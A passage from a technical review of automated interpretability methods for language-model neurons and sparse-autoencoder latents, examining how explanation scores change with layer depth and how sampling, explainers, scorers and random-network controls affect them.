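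Simulation and detection scores can show different trends across the same layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that token-local units score 0.8 on both, while context-dependent units score 0.3 on simulation and 0.8 on detection. If token-local units make up 70 percent of an early layer and 30 percent of a late layer, and the rest are context-dependent, the average simulation score falls from 0.65 to 0.45 while the average detection score stays at 0.8.

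| Layer | Token-local units | Average simulation score | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Late | 30% | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 | 0.8 |

The average simulation score falls by 0.20, and the average detection score doesn't change. The fall equals the change in the share of token-local units, 0.4, times the gap in simulation score between the two kinds of unit, 0.5. If common tokens reduced the detection score of token-local units to 0.7, the average detection score would rise from 0.73 to 0.77 between the same two layers, while the average simulation score would still fall.

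Whether the fall in simulation scores is an artifact depends partly on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know which passages activate a unit can rely on detection and treat the fall as an artifact. For predicting individual tokens, the fall is informative, because the explanation "medical text" doesn't reveal which tokens in a medical passage are active. A longer explanation might still supply that information, so the low score wouldn't prove that the unit can't be described.

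We can't confirm from the averages alone that the mix is responsible. Suppose both layers have equal numbers of token-local and context-dependent units. From the early layer to the late one, the simulation score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for token-local units and from 0.5 to 0.3 for context-dependent units. The layer averages are again 0.65 and 0.45, but now the difference comes from both kinds of unit scoring lower in the late layer.

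Researchers could distinguish the two cases by sorting the units by kind and giving each kind the same weight in every layer. With equal weights, both layers in the original example average 0.55 on simulation and the trend disappears. In the example with equal numbers, the full drop of 0.20 remains.

### OpenAI's token lookup table

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons with a lookup table of each neuron's average activation on every token. The table predicts the activation at a position using only the average for the token there, so the comparison bears directly on how much of a score is token-local.

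The table's score has a simple interpretation. Let T be the current token, a the activation and m(T) the table's entry. If the averages are accurate for the test text, the correlation between m(T) and a is

r = √(Var(m(T)) / Var(a))

A table can predict a neuron's activation as its average for the current token. The square of the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations is the share of the neuron's variance that the current token accounts for. No other prediction based only on the current token can have a higher correlation, so an explanation that correlates better than an accurate table must use context.

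In the 20 passages above, a quarter of the uses of "stop" activate the "stop" neuron, so the table predicts 0.25 on every "stop". Correlation ignores scale, so the table scores about 0.5, the same as the explanation "the word 'stop'". The exact explanation scores 1, and the gap of 0.5 comes from the preceding word. On top-and-random passages, the table would also score about 1, leaving almost no gap, so that kind of sampling can make a context-dependent neuron look token-local.

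The comparison included a third method, in which GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the table's top entries. If a neuron is active on hundreds of unrelated tokens, a table can store them easily but a short explanation can't list them, so the table would score well and GPT-4's description of it would score badly. If the ordinary explanation scores better than this description, seeing the tokens in context probably helped the explainer.

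GPT-2 XL's scores may fall because its later neurons depend less on the current token, or because those neurons are harder to explain for other reasons. The gap between the table's score and the explanations' score at each layer would be more informative. If only the table's score fell, that would suggest the explanations describe context well enough to make up for the loss, whereas a fall in both would suggest they miss whatever the later neurons depend on instead of the current token.

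Bills and colleagues also used the comparison between explanations and token baselines to look for interesting neurons, and found many non-trivial ones, including neurons for similes. However, they say that most of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8 are "not very interesting". This is consistent with many high scores coming from simple token patterns, but it doesn't give the share of such scores in any layer.

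The table also underestimates how many units are token-local, because it ignores neighbouring tokens. The comma neuron depends entirely on the previous token, so the table would predict it poorly. A table of token pairs would solve this, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of them too rare to give a reliable average.

Gao and colleagues use a method that needs less computation, an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G). It takes passages that activate a latent, cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which remaining tokens it can replace with a wildcard. The explanation is a set of short token patterns. For one latent, the patterns reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. For another, precision was only 0.06 and recall 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation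 of about 0.05. Comparing such scores across layers would cover token-local units that the single-token table misses. Gao and colleagues studied one layer near the end of each network, so their results don't show how the scores change with depth.

### The unknown mix of units

The formulas show how a change in the mix of units would affect a score, but the actual mix has to be measured. EleutherAI made a partial attempt at this in GPT-2. It selected latents whose strongest activations involved no more than 20 different tokens, then placed those tokens among 19 random ones. Latents that still activated apparently depended little on the surrounding text. Earlier layers had a substantial portion of such latents, which supports the assumption behind the two-layer example.

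Early units can still depend on context. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) studies the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where some parts of the attention step gather information from many positions in a way that depends little on which tokens are there. A neuron that receives this information can respond to the general content of a passage before any later layer has processed it. Layer number is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether each unit depends on context.

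The share of token-local units can also vary widely between networks and layers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took latents that seemed to respond to reasoning and inserted their most activating tokens into text without reasoning. Between 45 and 90 percent of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the model, layer and dataset. On one dataset, 55 percent of the latents in one Gemma 3 12B setup remained context-dependent, compared with fewer than 12 percent in several other Gemma setups. The paper tested only candidate reasoning latents, so these percentages don't apply to whole layers.

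Wang and colleagues drew latents at random from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model from Alibaba. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a stable meaning or function that no surface pattern could account for. In an ordinary SAE trained on single tokens, 17.2 percent of latents passed, compared with 34.8 percent in an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text from the same layer. The share of high-level latents therefore depends on how the SAE is trained as well as on the layer, so changing the training method could change the trend across layers even if the network and the scoring formula stayed the same.

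## Experiments that change the text samples, the explainer or the scorer

An experiment can keep the units fixed, change one part of the pipeline and record how far the scores move. Whether the depth trend moves as well depends on where the change has its effect. If a change raises the average score by G(ℓ) at layer ℓ, the difference between a late and an early layer changes by

G(late) − G(early)

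For example, a new prompt that raises scores by 0.05 in late layers and 0.01 in early ones reduces the fall in scores from early to late layers by 0.04. An experiment at one layer gives only one value of G, and one that pools several layers gives only an average.

### Choosing passages for the explainer

Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the passages that the explainer reads, using more than 500 latents from Gemma 2 9B. They gave the explainer only the strongest activating passages, a random sample of all activating passages, or equal numbers from each part of the activation range. They tested every explanation in the same way, on 100 passages that activate the latent (ten from each tenth of its activation range) and 100 that don't.

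| Passages shown to the explainer | Median fuzzing | Median detection | Median embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over the activation range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

For the embedding score, a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors. The score is the AUROC from ranking the passages by their similarity to the explanation. Explanations written from the strongest passages score highest on this measure but lowest on fuzzing and detection, so the direction of the sampling effect depends on the scorer.

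The medians differ by only a few hundredths, but the scores of individual latents can change much more. For a layer 8 latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole activation range showed that the latent also responds to "buff" and "Buffy", and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For a layer 32 latent, the explainer recognised descriptions of food and leftovers in the strongest passages, and its explanation scored 0.89. When given a random draw instead, it wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.57.

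With passages from the whole range, the layer 8 latent scores 0.38 higher than the layer 32 latent. With the strongest passages, the layer 32 latent scores 0.09 higher. Paulo and colleagues chose these two latents as illustrations, so the comparison is not evidence about layers 8 and 32 in general. The sampling comparison is not broken down by layer, so the difference in medians could be the same at every depth.

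Bills and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about random passages. Atkinson and Feucht report that highly activating examples helped their explainer more than random ones did. The two results probably don't conflict, because Paulo and colleagues drew at random only from passages that activate the latent. A random text seldom activates a given neuron, so it gives the explainer little evidence of what the neuron responds to.

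### Weak activations

Explanations based on the strongest passages are more specific and wrongly match fewer inactive passages. But they also miss more of the weakly activating passages, and their accuracy drops faster as activation weakens. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only on the strongest passages would hide this loss.

The loss could create a depth trend if some layers have more units whose weak activations differ from their strong ones. Suppose an explanation catches 95 percent of the strongest tenth of a unit's activating passages, and this percentage falls in equal steps to 50 percent for the weakest tenth. Its recall over the whole range is then 0.725. For a more uniform unit, recall might be 0.95 throughout. If the proportion of less uniform units is 40 percentage points higher in a late layer than in an early one, average recall over the whole range is 0.09 lower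 in the late layer, but recall on the strongest tenth is the same in both.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared SAE latents with the latents of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. Accuracy fell faster towards weak activations for the SAE latents, even though the explainer saw passages from the whole activation range for both kinds of latent. The comparison covers several language models but doesn't separate their layers, so it supports the idea that the drop in accuracy varies between units without showing that it varies with depth.

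### Choosing passages for the scorer

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) directly measures how top-and-random sampling affects scores. It examines SAE latents from Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which take the place of tokens here.

The 17 latents examined closely had all passed a test of whether their activating examples share a recognisable pattern. Seven were "graded", meaning they were strongly active on one amino acid in some settings and weakly active on many of its other occurrences. The other ten were "context-restricted", meaning they were active on only a small part of an amino acid's occurrences, such as cysteines that bind zinc.

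Jedryszek and Crook then calculated how well the simplest explanation, the name of the amino acid, would score with a perfect simulator. The simulator predicts 1 wherever that amino acid occurs and 0 everywhere else.

| Test material | Graded latents | Context-restricted latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random stretches of protein | median 0.68 | median 0.08 |
| Five strongly activating and five random stretches | 0.52 to 0.96 | median 0.47 (range 0.21 to 0.75) |

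For the context-restricted latents, the median rises from 0.08 to 0.47 even though the explanation is equally incomplete in both tests. The calculation uses no language model, so the whole increase comes from the test material. The random stretches contain many cysteines on which a zinc latent does not activate, but top-and-random sampling includes too few of these cysteines to lower the score much.

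A rough calculation shows how much this could change a trend. Suppose the graded latents typically score 0.74 on top-and-random material, the middle of their range, and the share of context-restricted latents grows by 40 percentage points from an early layer to a late one. If we treat the medians as averages, the mean score falls by 0.4 × (0.68 − 0.08) = 0.24 on random material but by only 0.4 × (0.74 − 0.47) = 0.11 on top-and-random material, so top-and-random sampling would hide more than half of the fall.

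This result agrees with what the "stop" neuron example suggested about top-and-random sampling, and it is stronger evidence because the latents and activations are real. But all 17 latents come from layer 20, a middle layer of 48, and they are the ones that passed a test that favours simple amino-acid patterns. The 40-point growth is also hypothetical, and if it were half as large, both falls would be half as large too.

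Units that rarely activate need many samples if they are scored on random material alone. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws informative inputs more often. It then gives those inputs less weight, so the score still reflects the full range of inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues use a model-guided version to choose the inputs that human raters see.

### Passage length

Paulo and colleagues expect 32-token passages to be too short for some units, but the scores didn't change significantly when they varied the length slightly.

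This result rules out a large effect on the typical latent, but a few latents could still gain a lot. If 5 percent of latents gained 0.2 from longer passages, the mean would rise by only 0.01 and the median by even less. If such latents made up 2 percent of an early layer and 20 percent of a late one, longer passages would add 0.004 to the early average and 0.04 to the late one, enough to affect a trend across layers. Testing this would require much longer passages and separate results for each layer. Paulo and colleagues left long-range latents for future work, because longer passages would mean showing the explainer fewer passages or paying for a stronger explainer.

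The length of the text run through the network also matters. When the texts were lengthened from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used to train the SAEs, the share of Gemma latents that never activated fell from 15 percent to 5 percent. Some latents may therefore need several hundred tokens of earlier text before they activate. Short texts leave these latents out of the average score. Longer texts would include them, but an explainer that still saw only 32 tokens might describe them badly, which could lower the average. If these latents are concentrated in certain layers, text length would change the trend across layers.

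### How often a unit is active

The explainer has fewer passages to read for units that rarely activate, but this seems to lower scores only slightly. When Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 10 passages instead of 40, median fuzzing accuracy dropped from 0.76 to 0.73, and showing 60 was no better than showing 40. If an extra 20 percent of a late layer's units had only 10 passages each, the layer's average accuracy would fall by about 0.006.

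Leaving out rare units can have a larger effect. Suppose rare units score 0.60 and all others 0.80, and rare units make up 10 percent of an early layer and 40 percent of a late one. With every unit included, the averages are 0.78 and 0.72. If a minimum activation count excludes the rare units, both averages become 0.80 and the decline between layers disappears.

The number of units below such a minimum depends on the text and the dictionary. In the large Gemma SAEs, using text closer to the training data cut the share of latents with at most 200 activations from 30 percent to 15 percent. In the SAEs with 16,000 latents, the share was about 10 percent even on the original web text. Paulo and colleagues report these shares as averages over layers, so they don't show whether a minimum would exclude more units in early or late layers.

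Very active units can also be a problem. Jedryszek and Crook first compared Boltz-1 latents in a high-frequency band and found almost none that were clearly interpretable. They then sampled from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, where 17 of 141 latents passed their test. They picked this band knowing that an effect they were looking for was concentrated there, so the 12 percent pass rate doesn't describe Boltz-1 as a whole. Still, if a study sampled mostly frequent latents in one layer and less frequent ones in another, the sampling could create a difference between the layers.

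Layers in Boltz-1 differ in how often their latents are active. In a separate analysis of 21 layers, Jedryszek and Crook used biological labels instead of written explanations. They tested whether latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained match a label more often than other latents. Between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, selecting the reappearing latents raised the share that matched a label by a factor of 1.97 when percentiles were calculated over all layers together, and by 1.72 when they were calculated within each layer. The two calculations put different latents in this band. A layer comparison could avoid this problem by matching units on their actual activation frequency instead of their percentile.

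### Better explainers and better prompts

Bills and colleagues report that average scores rise with the explainer's capability, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than humans. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a post about EleutherAI's pipeline, also reports that better models write better explanations of GPT-2 latents. The models explained 350 latents and the one human annotator explained 35, so the human result is much less certain.

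Paulo and colleagues compared three models and human annotators on Gemma latents:

| Explainer | Median fuzzing | Median detection | Median simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The two larger models do as well as the humans on fuzzing and detection, but the humans are ahead by 0.06 or more on simulation. Bills and colleagues relied mainly on simulation, so their finding that humans beat GPT-4 fits this pattern. Human explanations may contain details that help predict single tokens but aren't needed for the easier tests. The human and simulation figures cover only 100 latents, and none of the figures in this comparison are split by layer.

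Changing the prompt can matter as much as changing the model. The original prompt lists every token with its activation, which makes the text hard to read. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) tried four simpler formats on GPT-2 XL neurons. The most successful, called Summary, shows the plain text followed by a list of the highly activating tokens.

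| Explainer | Simulation score, original prompt | Simulation score, Summary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 |

These are averages for randomly chosen neurons, with standard errors of about 0.004 for GPT-3.5 and 0.005 for GPT-4. The new prompt brought GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4's level and made no significant difference to GPT-4, so GPT-4's original advantage probably came partly from its ability to read an awkward format. Five of the paper's authors also rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The average rating rose from 3.49 to 4.31 for GPT-3.5, but only from 4.37 to 4.40 for GPT-4.

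Lee and colleagues also found a selection effect. Among neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, GPT-4 did best with the original prompt, but this advantage disappeared for randomly chosen neurons. They attribute the advantage to having selected neurons that had already scored high with GPT-4 and that same prompt. Studies that restrict each layer to its "interpretable" units can similarly inherit the biases of the method used to select them.

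### When explainers disagree

Different explainers often describe the same latent differently. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding out why explanations fail and applies it to all 16,384 latents of an SAE at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every latent.

The tool splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase has a weight w of one divided by the number of phrases its explainer wrote, so that long explanations don't count for more. If Eₖ of the three explainers contribute to group k, the consensus score is

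consensus = (1/3) Σₖ [(Eₖ − 1)/2 × (sum of w in group k)]

When each explainer writes one phrase, the consensus is 1 if all three agree, 1/3 if only two agree, and 0 if all differ. Low consensus can also come from differences in the explainers' inputs. Llama read 20 passages from across the activation range, while the other explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public database, and were generated with other settings.

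Three interpretability researchers used the passages, the consensus and the scores to label some of the latents, and a classifier extended each researcher's labels to the rest. By these labels, 45 to 51 percent of latents were well explained, depending on the researcher. For another 5 to 9 percent, the explanations missed a pattern visible in the passages. A further 43 to 46 percent had no coherent pattern that the researchers could see.

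Based on these figures, a better explainer would raise the average score at layer 31 only slightly. If it raised the score of every latent with a missed pattern by 0.2, the average would rise by 0.01 to 0.02. Low scores at that layer would mostly be due to the SAE, and a trend caused by those low-scoring latents would remain with a different explainer.

The classifier's labels are too unreliable to settle the matter. Kim and colleagues compared them with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. The researchers' own labels reached an average F1 of 0.60 to 0.65 over the categories, but the classifier's reached only 0.23 to 0.29. Some latents that look incoherent may also have a pattern that is hard to see in short passages. One researcher first rejected the explanation "missing" for a latent, then accepted it after noticing that the passages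 expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". Kim and colleagues add that latents with several meanings, or latents that are easier to describe by their effect on the output, might need their own category.

These doubts matter because *From Input to Output* found that revised explanations nearly closed a gap between layers. That study scored effects on the output, which may be simple to describe even when a latent's inputs are confusing. DECODE covers one layer and doesn't test other sets of explainers, so it can't show whether the share of incoherent latents changes with depth.

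### Better scorers

A stronger scorer can raise the score of an explanation that hasn't changed. Paulo and colleagues gave the same explanations to three scorers:

| Scorer | Median fuzzing | Median detection | Median simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Llama 70B and Claude perform about equally on fuzzing, but Claude gets higher simulation scores. Simulation is the harder task, so its results depend more on the scorer's ability. Atkinson and Feucht report that simulators in Bills and colleagues' experiments also improved with size but still performed worse than humans.

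One latent in layer 8 of Gemma shows why simulation is harder. It was explained as web addresses that contain query parameters, and this explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, while for simulation it had to work out which parts of an address activate the latent.

Some of the disagreement between tests comes from weak simulators. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 70B with Claude as the simulator for 100 explanations, the rank correlation between simulation and fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75. The correlation between simulation and detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38, so most of that disagreement remained.

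Settings that seem trivial can greatly lower a score. Jedryszek and Crook's test asks a language model to pick the odd one out of five protein segments, so guessing gives 0.20. On 20 latents that plainly respond to one amino acid, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.17 when its answers were limited to 16 tokens and 0.97 when the limit was 512. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 even with the 16-token limit, because it tended to reply with only the number, as the program required. If Jedryszek and Crook had not tested latents whose meaning they already knew, they could have mistaken the effect of the token limit for a lack of interpretable latents.

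Such a limit doesn't affect all units equally. In the main experiment, the judge used an average of 351 tokens on latents that reappeared in separately trained SAEs and 473 on the others. Jedryszek and Crook explain that simple latents get short, confident answers, while ambiguous ones can use up the whole allowance. A tighter limit would therefore cut off more answers about ambiguous latents. If such latents were more common in late layers, the limit alone could lower scores there. All of the tests with a language model used layer 20, so they don't rule this out.

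### Comparing pipelines at several depths

Lee and colleagues sampled the same number of neurons from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers (20 per layer for GPT-3.5), but they reported only averages over all layers, so their results don't show whether a new prompt changes the depth trend. Their standard errors imply an uncertainty of up to 0.03 for a single layer, about as large as the gain from the new prompt. Grouping the layers into thirds would reduce the uncertainty of each average to about 0.007, which is small enough to reveal a large difference in the gain between groups.

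They also measured how closely GPT-3.5's explanations resembled the ones GPT-4 had written for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. For the 20 best-scoring neurons of every layer, the Summary prompt raised the similarity from 0.852 to 0.890. The increase was smaller, from 0.882 to 0.903, for the 1,000 best-scoring neurons in the whole network, most of which are in the first few layers.

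The gain was 0.038 for the group spread evenly over the layers and 0.021 for the group dominated by early layers. This difference is consistent with a better prompt helping later layers more, which would make any decline in scores across layers less steep. But the early group's explanations started closer to GPT-4's, so they had less room to improve. The gain also measures similarity to GPT-4's explanations rather than accuracy.

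Paulo and colleagues measured scores across depth with one pipeline, and compared pipelines without separating the results by layer. An experiment could do both by scoring the same early-layer units with both pipelines, and the same late-layer units with both. If the change in a unit's score between pipelines has a standard deviation of 0.15, using 500 units per layer would give a standard error of about 0.01 for G(late) − G(early), the difference between the average changes in the two layers. By Paulo and colleagues' estimates, scoring the 2,000 explanations would cost about $14 by fuzzing with Llama 70B and about $72 by simulation.

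## Controls with randomly initialised networks

To measure how well a network scores when it has learned nothing, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights and put the latents through the usual explanation pipeline. Changing the explainer or the scorer doesn't provide this baseline. The scores were often about as high as those for trained networks. In the smaller networks, they also fell with depth. Without the random networks for comparison, this trend would look like a result of learning.

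### Five versions of each network

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each size, which differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before the first layer.

| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
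| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | random, with the mean and variance of the trained embeddings |
| Re-randomised, original embeddings | random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | learned |
| Control | learned | new random noise each time a token occurs |

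Training can change the typical size of a network's weights, which affects how fast the residual stream grows from layer to layer. The re-randomised versions keep the trained network's weight sizes, but the step 0 version does not.

In all three random versions, a token such as "stop" still has the same embedding every time it occurs. The control keeps the trained layers but feeds them a new random vector each time a token occurs, so no latent can respond consistently to a word. Heap and colleagues expected this control to score at chance.

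Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of the smallest models, every second layer of the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and kept only the 32 most active on each token. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. The paper reports the scores as AUROC.

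### Scores by layer

The scores of the trained and randomised versions largely overlap, while the control stays near 0.5 at every depth. The overlap is greatest in the larger models. In the smallest models, the gap between the two versions is wider and the scores vary less regularly from layer to layer.

Whether scores fall with depth depends on model size. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, Heap and colleagues found that fuzzing and detection scores both fell overall with depth, with similar results for the trained and randomised versions. Random layers contain no learned concepts, so more abstract concepts in later layers cannot explain the whole fall, although someone who scored only the trained versions could easily have concluded that they did. Another possible cause is that the embedding makes up a smaller part of the residual stream as each layer adds its output,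 which could make individual tokens harder for an SAE to pick out.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, scores did not fall overall with depth. Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs for this model on only 1 million tokens, far too few for the SAEs to reconstruct its activations well. These SAEs scored slightly lower than the better-trained ones in the earliest layers, and their scores then dropped sharply with depth. Poor SAE training can apparently produce a steep depth trend, even in a network where better-trained SAEs show none.

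The 6.9-billion model is different again, because there the trained version seems to get worse in the later layers. Heap and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, but they print the individual results for two randomly chosen latents per layer. Averaging those gives a rough profile, with eight latents in each half of the network:

| Version of the 6.9-billion model | AUROC, layers 0 to 12 | AUROC, layers 16 to 28 | AUROC, all sampled layers |
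|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Re-randomised, original embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Averaged over all layers, the trained version's scores are indistinguishable from those of the random versions, but the trends differ. The trained version's average score falls by 0.13 from the earlier half of the layers to the later half, while those of the random versions rise by 0.03 to 0.07. The trained trend is therefore about 0.18 lower than the average random trend, with a standard error of roughly 0.06. Sixteen latents per version is a small sample, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it agrees with what Heap and colleagues observed in the full set of 100 latents per layer. In this model, unlike the small ones, the fall seems to depend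 on training.

That doesn't settle whether the later latents are harder to describe, because some of their low scores come from weak explanations. For one trained latent in layer 24, all five printed passages contain the word "note", mostly in phrases such as "note that". The explanation was "transitional phrases or words", which scored 0.80. For a latent in layer 28, all five passages mention the name Procter, usually as part of Procter & Gamble. The explanation described fragments of words and scored 0.71. If better explanations raised both latents to 0.95, the average for the later half would rise from 0.79 to 0.84, removing more than a third of the fall in scores.

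The explainer made similar mistakes with random networks. In layer 16 of the random network with original embeddings, one latent has the word "blind" in every printed passage, yet its explanation is about "various nouns of different types" and scores 0.67. So the explainer doesn't fail only on learned concepts, and two bad explanations in late trained layers don't prove that it fails more often there.

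Scores also rose with model size in every version except the control. OpenAI had reported the opposite for neurons. Heap and colleagues think the rise may come from the larger SAEs, whose latents can each be more specific. Since the rise also occurs with random weights, it can't be due only to larger models learning better concepts.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues suspected that the similar scores came from different kinds of latent. To check this, they measured how widely each latent spreads its activation over different tokens. Let A(t) be a latent's total activation on token t in the passages that activate it most strongly. The share of its activation on that token, and the entropy of those shares, are

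p(t) = A(t) / Σᵤ A(u)

H = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t)

A latent that activates only on "stop" has p = 1 for that token and an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of log 4, and a wider spread gives a higher value. The printed values range from 0 to 0.74 and appear to be rescaled entropies, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

The same two latents per layer give these averages:

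| Version of the 6.9-billion model | Entropy, layers 0 to 12 | Entropy, layers 16 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step 0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, new embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, original embeddings | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.56 | 0.52 |

This matches the pattern Heap and colleagues describe for their full samples. Entropy rises with depth in the trained network, stays low in the randomised ones and is high at every depth in the control.

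Some latents in the later layers of the random networks are as simple as anything in layer 0. In layer 24 of the network with random weights and random embeddings, one latent activates on the word "vegetables" and has an entropy of 0 and an AUROC of 0.96. In layer 28 of the network that kept its embeddings, another activates on the ampersand and has an AUROC of 1. Other latents in these networks respond to short lists of unrelated tokens. One of them scored 0.92 with an explanation that names "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".

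The trained network has latents of a different kind in its late layers. One in layer 20 activates on the first parts of people's surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and an AUROC of 0.90. Another, in layer 16, activates on numbers that serve as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, with an entropy of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.96. Fuzzing gives these latents about the same scores as the ones for "vegetables" and the ampersand, because it only tests whether the scorer can recognise the right tokens.

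A latent can have high entropy without being abstract. In the later half of the network, average entropy is 0.52 in both the trained version and the control, but the average score is 0.79 in the trained version and 0.47 in the control. The control's latents activate on many unrelated tokens, so the explainer has no shared pattern to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore looked at entropy and score together. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to score lower. This relation was weaker in the trained network, where some latents had both high entropy and a high score.

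Entropy is also a poor measure of whether a latent depends on context. A latent that activates on "stop" only after "don't" has an entropy of 0, although it depends on the previous word. One that activates on both "Note" and "note" has an entropy above 0 because these are different tokens, although it responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly. A rise in entropy with depth is good evidence that the latents change, but it doesn't measure what share of them depend on context.

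### What a flat profile can hide

The 1-billion-parameter model shows why flat scores are hard to interpret. Its average score stays about the same across layers, but in the trained version entropy rises and the latents shift from responding to single tokens to responding to wider groups of tokens.

The level scores that Paulo and colleagues found in most of Gemma 2 9B could mask a similar change. Scores could stay level because the later layers contain much the same sort of latent as the middle ones, or because the latents become more complex but the explainer still describes them equally well, and the scores alone don't favour either explanation. A randomly initialised copy of Gemma might also score about the same at every layer, in which case the level scores would be very weak evidence about what the network had learned.

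Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's score at each layer does not isolate the learned part, because the scores belong to different latents. A trained latent for surnames and a random latent for "vegetables" could both score 0.9 while representing different things. For most of the Pythia results the difference would be roughly zero, which would wrongly suggest that training had added nothing that words can describe.

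A random baseline is better at ruling out explanations of a trend than at confirming them. If scores fall equally in trained and random networks, learned complexity isn't needed to explain the fall. If only the trained network's scores fall, as in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, training matters in some way, but the cause could still be a shift towards units that the explainer describes poorly. Comparing latents of similar entropy across layers would help test for this.

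### Why random networks have describable latents

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may themselves make activations sparser.

The argument for preservation starts with a vector z that has many entries, few of them far from zero. A matrix D turns it into a shorter vector x of the kind found in a network:

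x = Dz + noise

If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

Multiplying x by W leaves the sparse z unchanged but changes the directions that represent it from the columns of D to the columns of WD. We can train an SAE on Wx to find the new directions, just as we could train one on x to find the old ones.

Token embeddings fit this description exactly. Each embedding can be written as Ez, where the columns of E are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and z has a 1 in the current token's entry and 0 everywhere else. No nonzero vector can be sparser than z, and z is just as sparse when E is random. This may be why the two re-randomised versions score about equally well, although only one of them has learned embeddings.

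Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random feed-forward network on artificial data. They built 256-dimensional vectors from 512 sparse features, with about five active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. SAEs needed far fewer active latents to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise, but this difference was much smaller after both had passed through the random network. The outputs were fairly sparse for both inputs, which supports the idea that random layers can create sparsity as well as preserve it. Vectors from GloVe, an older method of representing words, also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

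Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia. In the control, noise passes through many layers and the resulting latents still score at chance, which suggests that sparsity isn't enough for a high explanation score. The comparison is imperfect because the control's layers are trained, but the result fits the simpler view that explanations of random networks succeed because each token has a constant vector.

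### Tests in which training made a difference

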